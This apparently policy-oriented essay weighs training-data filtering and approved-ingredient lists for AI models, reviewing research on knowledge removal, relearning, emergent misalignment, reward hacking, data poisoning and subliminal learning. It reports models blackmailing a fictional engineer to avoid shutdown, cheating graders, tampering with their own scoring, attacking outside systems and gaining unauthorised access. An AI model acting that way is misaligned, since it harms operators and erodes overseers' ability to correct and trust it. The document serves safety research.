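Researchers usually test this by filtering documents on a subject out of the training data, training a model from scratch on the rest, and comparing it with a model trained on everything. The filtered models typically know much less about the subject and lose little elsewhere. But these models are far smaller than frontier models, and further training can often restore what they missed. The experiments also test negative lists, because the researchers remove specified material instead of admitting only approved material.

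### From a word list to a trained model

*Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes each filtering step in detail. The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the total.

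A word search can't distinguish a paper about making a virus more infectious from a news report about a pandemic. The second step therefore uses a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It checks only the flagged documents and estimates whether each one contains the unwanted knowledge.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens richer in scientific and instructional material. It trained one model on all of this text. For the strongly filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the general documents and 9.4% of the later ones. For the weakly filtered model, the team used the classifier only on the later material and removed 5% of that material. Most of the filtering therefore came from a long list of banned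 words, and the classifier played a smaller part than the pipeline's design suggests.

Even with the classifier, the filters wrongly removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. The team accepted such losses because it wanted to miss as few dangerous documents as possible.

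To avoid handling dangerous material, the team used WMDP-Bio as a proxy. It is a set of multiple-choice questions about biological facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, against 25% by guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options.

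The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject, lowered scores slightly more. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. These are good results for a simple method, but the questions test recall of facts, so they don't show whether a model could help someone through a laboratory procedure.

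The 33% reduction in above-chance accuracy mentioned earlier was a small change in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues report that in Anthropic's experiment, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on questions where guessing scores 25%, so even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing. The fall was larger than the margin of error, but it is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that could otherwise answer most of the questions.

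The same team found that a good classifier doesn't necessarily make a good filter. It compared six ways of identifying harmful documents, using examples written by language models. The most accurate was to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply written criteria. But when the team added this as a second check after its chosen classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real training documents differed too much from the artificial examples. A regulator therefore couldn't approve a filter just by checking how well it sorts a set of samples.

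Some commercial developers also filter their data. OpenAI said it filtered its open-weight model's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are "incredibly secretive" about such work. EleutherAI found that none of the developers who had mentioned filtering said precisely what they removed or how they tested the result.

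### Removing words instead of documents

Dangerous or unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. An article about growing vegetables in water, for example, may mention *E. coli* and salmonella once. A filter that works on whole documents can remove that mention only by removing the entire article.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model could read the unwanted tokens as context but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model couldn't read them either. The models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology.

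With the placeholder method, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams. When Rathi and Radford asked the filtered models health questions, one wrongly replied that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

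Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, although a larger model might be expected to fill gaps better. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In this range, growth apparently improves a model's ability to learn from the filtered material more than its ability to make up for missing it. The trend may not continue to frontier scale. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through.

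A model that is ignorant of a subject may also fail to recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The models trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

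Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the labels, the filter became much less effective, and even a small increase in the error rate weakened it. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, and a large enough model can still learn most permitted subjects from what remains. But stricter filtering also lowered the models' performance in every area.

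### How long does the ignorance last?

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so its safeguards have to survive retraining. EleutherAI retrained its models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

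But training on 305 million tokens is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing EleutherAI's safeguard would cost less than $100 in computation, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. EleutherAI argues that collecting that text may be the harder part, because the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. This argument is stronger for knowledge that only experts can recognise than for knowledge in well-indexed public databases.

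In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder by using the excluded documents. They again used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material, and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a selection of the removed documents, which made the model less likely to predict their text.

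Glarou and Jaggi then retrained the models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens and the DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, so DETER seems to work better on larger models. It somewhat reduced performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to preserve, and had little effect on general text.

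Even the larger number is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and every model Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually caught up. Both numbers are far smaller than EleutherAI's 305 million. The EleutherAI models were almost seven times larger and had to answer factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's only had to predict medical prose, which is probably easier to relearn. Filtering's durability depends on what the model has to relearn, so no single figure can describe it.

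DETER trains on the excluded documents, so a closed list that simply banned them would ban this protection too. To allow DETER, the list would have to permit these documents for making knowledge harder to acquire but forbid them for ordinary training.

Retraining isn't even necessary if the user can supply the missing information. EleutherAI generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the defences withstood retraining followed by questions with the abstract attached. (Someone who has found the right paper can of course read it without a model, so the extra help may be limited. It would be greater if the model could combine several papers or explain a step that the reader didn't understand.)

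### Viruses missing from biological models

Developers of specialised biological models already leave out data for safety. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.

The exclusion left the model poor at predicting how mutations affect such viruses. But Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that further training restored much of this ability. They also found relevant information in the model's internal representations before this training, although its outputs had shown little sign of it. Evaluators who look only at a model's answers may therefore overestimate how much a filter has removed.

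Evo 2 has no unfiltered version, so nobody knows exactly how well it would have performed if its training data had included the missing viruses. Maiwald and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training protein models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral data. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but barely changed their predictions for other proteins.

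Filtering again hurt larger models more. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations. But the loss was uneven, and at the largest size the team could be confident of it in only one family of viruses. Retraining on the missing families reversed the loss at every size, and the most expensive case cost less than $80 in computation.

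The team also compared narrow and broad exclusions. In models with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries increased the overall effect on viral proteins by a factor of only about 1.6. The narrower exclusions mostly affected the removed families and didn't make the models bad at viruses in general. The models didn't easily learn about a missing family from other viruses, which is encouraging for proposals to restrict only the most hazardous biological data.

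A developer who followed the filter's rules exactly could still recover a good part of the missing skill. The team retrained its largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the model's original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one stayed behind.

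In *ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic sequences, AIDO.DNA-7B remained highly competitive at classifying viruses although its training data contained no viral sequences. The suggested explanation is that the model could have learned from remnants of viruses in the genomes of host organisms. If so, a closed list that permitted host genomes but not viral ones would still let in some viral material.

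### What a model can work out for itself

Text collections have similar impurities. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which learned basic French because some of those documents contained short French phrases. A list that approved sources by language or subject would admit many such fragments.

Even when no fragments of a subject remain in the data, a model can learn about it from similar subjects. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out chosen categories. A model trained on no stories about a deadline or time limit predicted them as well as an unfiltered model about 65% of the way through training. That makes sense, since a story about a deadline uses much the same language as any other children's story. Text about a specialised laboratory technique has less in common with the rest of the web, so the technique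 would probably be harder for a model to reconstruct.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that no training document states. A model trained on scattered clues about an unnamed city could identify it as Paris, and models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. In both cases, the models did this without seeing the clues together in a prompt or writing out any reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with another, in which models described the behaviour they were being trained to display.

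This undermines the idea that removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training data keeps a model from learning it. However, the models in the city experiment presumably already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to recognise it. Working out a complicated procedure from scattered hints is much harder. *Connecting the Dots* shows that the problem exists, but not how quickly a filtered model could recover dangerous expertise.

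Current frontier models can also reason through a problem in many steps and search the web, and neither ability depends on the missing document having been in the training data. Scientists originally worked out dangerous techniques from more ordinary science, and a sufficiently capable model might do the same, or might find the technique with a search tool. EleutherAI's experiment with abstracts was a simple version of such a search, since it gave the models the right passage and they used it.

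Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help in such cases. A model that lacks the knowledge has to reason at length about the subject, which gives monitoring software more text in which to detect a dangerous request. This defence works only where the developer controls access to the model, because someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can switch the monitoring off.

### Useful knowledge beside dangerous knowledge

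The hardest part of filtering may be deciding what to remove. Roland and colleagues point out that manufacturing vaccines and developing biological weapons require some of the same knowledge. Likewise, engineers need to know how people attack computer systems to protect them.

The side effects of filtering in these experiments reflect this overlap. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's medical filter slightly reduced biology scores, and DETER also damaged biology more than distant subjects. Filtering can make a model less useful to a biologist while leaving history and literature almost untouched, so average scores across many subjects hide the loss.

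Medicine was convenient to test because it has exams and plenty of text, but few people would want an assistant that knows no medicine. The experiments show that developers can remove a large, recognisable field. A safety rule would usually have to remove a much smaller set of facts from within a useful field. Anthropic tried to do that and got a modest result.

Researchers have proposed giving different users different models. EleutherAI suggests that a company could train a filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for approved users. Training a separate model for every purpose would be expensive, so Roland and colleagues developed a method that places each sensitive subject in its own removable part of one model. In a test with five combinations of subjects, that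 model performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models, at about a fifth of the training cost.

A closed list would permit fewer ingredients in public models than in models that only certain laboratories may use. But making parts of a model removable would help little if the developer released the complete model openly, because users could keep every part.

### Would a list of approved sources do better?

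Unlike a filter, a closed list doesn't depend on anyone recognising each dangerous document, which is an advantage when the filter is unreliable. EleutherAI's classifier, for example, was trained only on English text, so it might miss dangerous information in Korean. Under a closed list, a Korean website would stay out until someone had checked it.

A closed list has less of an advantage if the dangerous knowledge is mainly in reputable sources. The vast majority of what EleutherAI's filters removed from the later training material came from Semantic Scholar, a large index of scientific papers, and from general web text. The Semantic Scholar samples were often papers on biomedicine, public health and virology. A list of reputable sources would probably admit most of the journals that publish such papers.

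A list based on copyright has the same weakness. Rathi and Radford restored medical knowledge to their filtered models using medical papers from the Common Pile, the carefully licensed collection described earlier, and so did Glarou and Jaggi. A developer could train on that collection without copyright concerns and still give the model the knowledge that these researchers had tried to remove.

Officials could keep dangerous knowledge out of the permitted data by excluding whole fields or by approving papers one by one. Excluding fields would be easier to enforce but would remove much useful biology and medicine. Approving individual papers would preserve more, but officials would have to assess millions of them. They would probably use a classifier like EleutherAI's to filter the papers, so the closed list would have the same errors as the filter.

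Experiments give only indirect evidence about how a closed list would perform. Maiwald and colleagues found that a much broader exclusion of viral proteins had a somewhat larger effect and did little harm elsewhere, but proteins are easier to sort by origin than sentences are by subject. Roland and colleagues came closer to a closed list by assembling their training data from whole datasets, with virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics kept separate. Yet the general part included FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford chose for their medical experiment because it contained enough biomedical text to teach a model the subject.

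Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between training a model only on approved sources and training it on the open web with dangerous documents removed. Researchers could train one model each way on the same number of tokens, then compare what the models know about the forbidden subjects, before and after retraining and with and without a search tool. They would also need to compare general ability, because a model trained on too little good text might fail questions about those subjects only because it is weak at everything.

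A cheaper first step would be to test Comma, the model trained on the Common Pile, on EleutherAI's biology questions. The Common Pile includes a large set of medical papers, so Comma might well score higher than an unrestricted model of the same size.

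## Does clean data produce a well-behaved model?

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has little effect on whether it will lie to a user, help a fraudster or cheat on a task, because none of these requires specialist knowledge. Researchers therefore measure conduct separately, by giving the model a harmful request or a choice between two actions and recording what it does. These tests suggest that the choice of training text affects conduct considerably, but the models trained on the cleanest text haven't behaved best.

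### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the web's many stories about AI behaving badly make models behave worse. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic text, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chose badly in one model's synthetic text and well in the other's.

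The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

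| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 9% partly reflects training aimed at the test scenarios. The fall to 6% is better evidence because its scenarios were held back, although they had the same two-answer format and covered similar risks. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the scores between 40% and 51% may reflect guessing more than bad tendencies.

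Removing text helped, but adding text helped more, and doing both worked about as well as adding text alone. A rule that only excludes text would therefore miss most of the available improvement.

Much of the difference remained after all four models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action in 34% of the covered scenarios, and the model with good examples did so in 9%. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% or so of training before post-training worked almost as well as spreading them throughout. Models with the added examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

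These models were too small to carry out long tasks with software tools, so the experiment measured the choices they made in written answers. The team could also afford only one training run per version.

Anthropic has tried similar methods on much larger models. In 2025 it reported that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to prevent this, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They first trained a model on about 10,000 records, all showing a model declining to misbehave in situations much like the test, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

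The team then generated new records in which the model also explained its ethical reasons. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of the same material reduced it to about 1%. A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens did equally well. In its examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, so they don't resemble the test. The model trained on this dataset also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour.

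How the team prepared the advice data mattered as much as its subject. Claude had rewritten each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19%. Both versions might appear on a closed list as the same ingredient, "conversations in which an assistant gives ethical advice".

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. In line with this explanation, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI another name. The evidence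 comes from a company studying its own models in fictional scenarios, but it agrees with what Tice and colleagues found independently in small models.

### Removing too much

*Safety Pretraining* comes closer than either of these to testing a list that admits only harmless text. The team rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them, and counted how often each model complied with harmful requests. From the third row down, each row adds something to the one above it.

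| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All of the web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0, the safest | 43.8% |
| Plus mildly harmful pages, rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Plus conversations refusing the worst requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on those conversations | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags inside harmful passages | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest pages behaved worse than the one trained on everything. The team suggests that a model with no examples of harmful material never learns how to respond to it. That may be right, but the safest pages were presumably also less varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A five-point difference between two small models is much weaker evidence than the improvement further down the table.

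The team took these measurements after training the models on school mathematics. Before that, every model had received ordinary safety training and complied with almost no harmful requests. The mathematics contained nothing objectionable, but training on it nearly quadrupled the compliance rate of the model with standard pretraining. The rate for the model with all the safety measures barely rose.

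Experiments with toxic language also suggest that clean data doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models with more toxic text in their pretraining data produced more toxic output at first, but that methods applied afterwards reduced it more easily, apparently because the models had formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. Beyond a certain amount of toxic text, the benefit shrank. An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality made the output more toxic, so an official couldn't assume that well-written text is also the safest.

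Tice and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that after post-training, the model with added bad examples chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Many of their good examples described an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so they weren't free of harmful content either.

A closed list could allow some harmful text under conditions, as the EU does with additives. Officials could require developers to label or rewrite such text. A maximum amount would be harder to set, because nobody has worked out the best amount even for toxic language, the kind of bad data that researchers have studied most.

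### Small flaws with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a narrow fault in post-training data can affect a model's behavior in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and advocated enslaving humans.

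Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) and got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misconduct than absurdly wrong advice, and an inspector who reads samples is less likely to notice it.

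The effect is real but easy to exaggerate. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the best-known figure, misconduct in 20% of answers, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so the small models used in most filtering experiments may be poor guides to this problem.

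Bad advice seems to affect smaller models more than bad code does. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All four became misaligned, at rates between 17% and 35%. But the team used the same eight questions, so these rates are probably somewhat inflated too.

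Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000 and saw mild misconduct only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A developer with reasonable quality checks would catch that much bad data. But at 5%, an internal signal associated with toxic characters had already risen, while the model still passed the conduct tests. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate the misconduct.

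Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues think that pretraining text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that narrow bad examples strengthen those. Vetter and colleagues traced the relevant internal features to web stories about villains and domination. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the character-based explanation. They found that a model misbehaves more on questions that resemble its bad training examples, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between a question's distance from those examples and misconduct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open because each explanation rests on different models and data.

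Vetter and colleagues trained models on the web documents that most strongly activated the suspect features. These documents, all written by people, didn't reliably cause misalignment. When a language model turned the same content into pairs of instructions and responses, training on the pairs did. The format or the machine-written phrasing evidently mattered. Even if Wang and colleagues are right, a list that left out villains would therefore have treated the harmless version and the harmful one alike, because it would have judged texts by subject.

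Context can matter just as much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds on a control from the original experiment. In that control, the insecure code is presented as material for a security course, and the broad misconduct largely disappears. An official who looked only at the code couldn't tell the two datasets apart, so to approve such data properly, the official would have to read each answer together with its request.

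### Misconduct without bad text

Models can also pick up bad conduct in reinforcement learning, where they learn from answers they produce themselves. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini this way, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though nobody gave it bad answers to copy. The effect was stronger in a version that had received no safety training.

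Many developers accidentally reward wrong answers when a scoring program contains a loophole. To study this at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew a model could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and its misconduct then went well beyond the training tasks. In simulated security exercises, it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack.

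The model behaved well when no grader was apparent. Its written reasoning focused strongly on getting a high score, which suggests that it had learned to pursue rewards rather than to do harm for its own sake. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a model is still a risk to any system that holds the answer key.

A closed list that covered training environments could exclude those with loopholes, but someone would have to find the loopholes first. Qi and colleagues deliberately used environments with known faults. They warn that cheating is hard to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning and will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve. Good text may not prevent cheating either, since Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the training rewards it.

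### Impurities in approved ingredients

In February 2016, two months before the Reinheitsgebot's 500th anniversary, a Munich environmental group published tests of Germany's 14 most popular beers (Umweltinstitut, 2016). The group found glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, in all of them. The highest level was 29.74 micrograms per litre, almost 300 times the limit for drinking water, though there was no specific limit for beer.

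The brewers' association replied that traces of glyphosate turn up "almost everywhere", even in organic products, according to ESM Magazine's *German Beer Purity Under The Microscope As Weedkiller Found*. It also dismissed the findings because the group had tested so few samples. Germany's risk assessment institute saw no danger to health. It estimated that an adult would have to drink around 1,000 litres of beer a day to take in a harmful amount, according to Newshub's *German beer tainted with weedkiller* (2016).

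The weedkiller presumably arrived with the barley or another permitted ingredient, and nobody accused the brewers of adding it. A brewery could therefore follow the list exactly and still sell beer that contained weedkiller. Only testing the beer or the grain would reveal it. The list worked as intended, but drinkers who took "purity" literally had expected more.

Beer can also become contaminated after it leaves the brewery. In 2016 LAVES, the food safety office of Lower Saxony, tested 52 samples of draught beer from pubs and snack bars and found raised germ counts in nine. Dirty taps or pipes are a more likely cause than the recipe. A model's behaviour can similarly change when a customer trains it further, as *Safety Pretraining* showed with further training on mathematics.

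Clean data may not protect a model from deliberately planted documents by diluting them, even though dilution makes a trace of weedkiller fairly harmless. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a fault in models of every size, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

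A percentage-based purity standard, such as China's 5% limit, therefore offers little protection against this kind of attack. A few hundred documents among many millions would rarely appear in a sample, and might not look harmful if they did.

A closed list would do better than an open web crawl here, because an attacker couldn't simply set up a new website and wait for a developer to copy it. The attacker would have to get the documents into an approved source, which is still possible where the public can contribute, as on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Officials could approve a fixed copy of such a site, which would keep out later additions but not anything already there. It is also unclear whether so few documents would be enough at frontier scale, since the largest model in the experiment was much smaller.

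### What tests of conduct must cover

An ingredient rule can exclude certain material from a model's training and, if written to do so, require certain helpful material. Both can shift a model's tendencies, but the same ingredients can produce a well-behaved model or a badly behaved one. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the large open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code for 40 steps. At step 8 it had learned at least 93% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. By step 40 it was clearly misaligned, with the same training data.

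A regulator could not tell those two versions apart from a list of materials, so one who cares about conduct would have to test the model as well. Testing matters most after narrow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where small choices by the developer can have broad effects. It should continue after release if customers can train the model further. It should also include a round of harmless training, because the models in *Safety Pretraining* looked equally safe when tested without it.

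A performance rule for AI would be much less reliable than the one for bicycle helmets, because nobody can list every situation a model will meet. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary conduct tests that their cheating model was misaligned. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud in new test scenarios, a year after the blackmail results had drawn attention to the problem.

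Real incidents have exposed the same weakness. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tested the models on an exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

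The company then searched its training data and environments for the source of one fault, the models' tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It found no definitive cause, but adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced the tendency. If Anthropic couldn't trace the fault with full access to its own records, an outside official with a list of approved ingredients probably couldn't either.

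Testing is also weak against planted faults, because a fault may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it, and testers may never try that input. Controlling sources is more useful there, since it can keep out the documents that plant the fault. For misconduct that comes from rewards or overlong training, the source list is nearly useless and testing is the better tool, though imperfect.

Tests are also less reliable when the training data resembles them. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios similar to their test, the models misbehaved less on the test but did no better on the broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. A regulator would therefore have to keep some scenarios secret and forbid developers from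 training on anything copied from them. That prohibition is also an ingredient rule, but a short negative list would be enough for it.

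## How would a list treat synthetic data, teacher models and other components?

German brewers may use a clarifying agent that they filter out again, because the beer law covers only what stays in the beer. A list for AI training could apply the same test and require approval only for components that leave a lasting trace in the finished model. Most components would still need approval, because most leave such a trace. Even a component that contributes no text can change how a model behaves, and the change can remain after the component is removed.

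### Weights, scorers, environments and software

A developer who starts from an existing model's weights keeps the effects of its earlier training, except where later training overwrites them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how long these effects last in ten reward models. Reward models score answers during reinforcement learning, and developers usually make them by further training a language model on people's choices between answers.

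The team had the reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same choices. Across all ten reward models, the Llama-based ones favoured words about achievement and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. The pretrained models they were built on already differed in this way. The difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models with identical data and settings.

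The difference was only medium-sized, and neither answer is dangerous. Still, a list that approved the preference data but did not cover the starting model would not have distinguished between the two products. The list has to count inherited weights as an ingredient, along with everything that went into them.

Reward models and other scorers are easier to mistake for tools, because their output is a number. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a scorer that had an obvious effect on ChatGPT's word choice. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, which OpenAI eventually traced to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

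OpenAI had applied the signal only when training that personality, but the habit grew almost as fast in answers given without that personality. The company then found many goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and thinks that reusing models' answers as training data reinforced the habit. It removed the signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. A scorer that gave flattering answers slightly higher marks could presumably have spread flattery the same way, and users would have been slower to complain because flattery is harder to notice than goblins.

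Models also pick up habits from the environments they practise in, as Anthropic showed in experiments with environments where models could cheat. Outsiders don't know the details of Anthropic's training, so the UK AI Security Institute reproduced an earlier result of this kind with code and models that anyone can examine. An environment therefore needs an entry on the list just as a text does, and the entry has to cover both the task and the scoring rule.

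Most software is closer to the clarifying agent. A program that runs models or stores files affects speed and cost, but replacing it with a competitor's should make little difference to what the model learns. Software that writes, scores or selects training data, however, can change what the model learns.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on data written by another model, its teacher, can pick up one of the teacher's traits even when the data has nothing to do with that trait. They called this effect subliminal learning. It undermines the obvious precaution of checking what the teacher wrote.

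*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers train the student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about cats. They then ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it mentions cats.

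Cloud and colleagues published their results in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of a GPT-4.1 teacher named its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

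The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same weights, under certain conditions a training step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The student therefore becomes more like the teacher in general, whatever the outputs are about. There is no reason to expect this if the two models started from different weights.

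### How robust is the effect?

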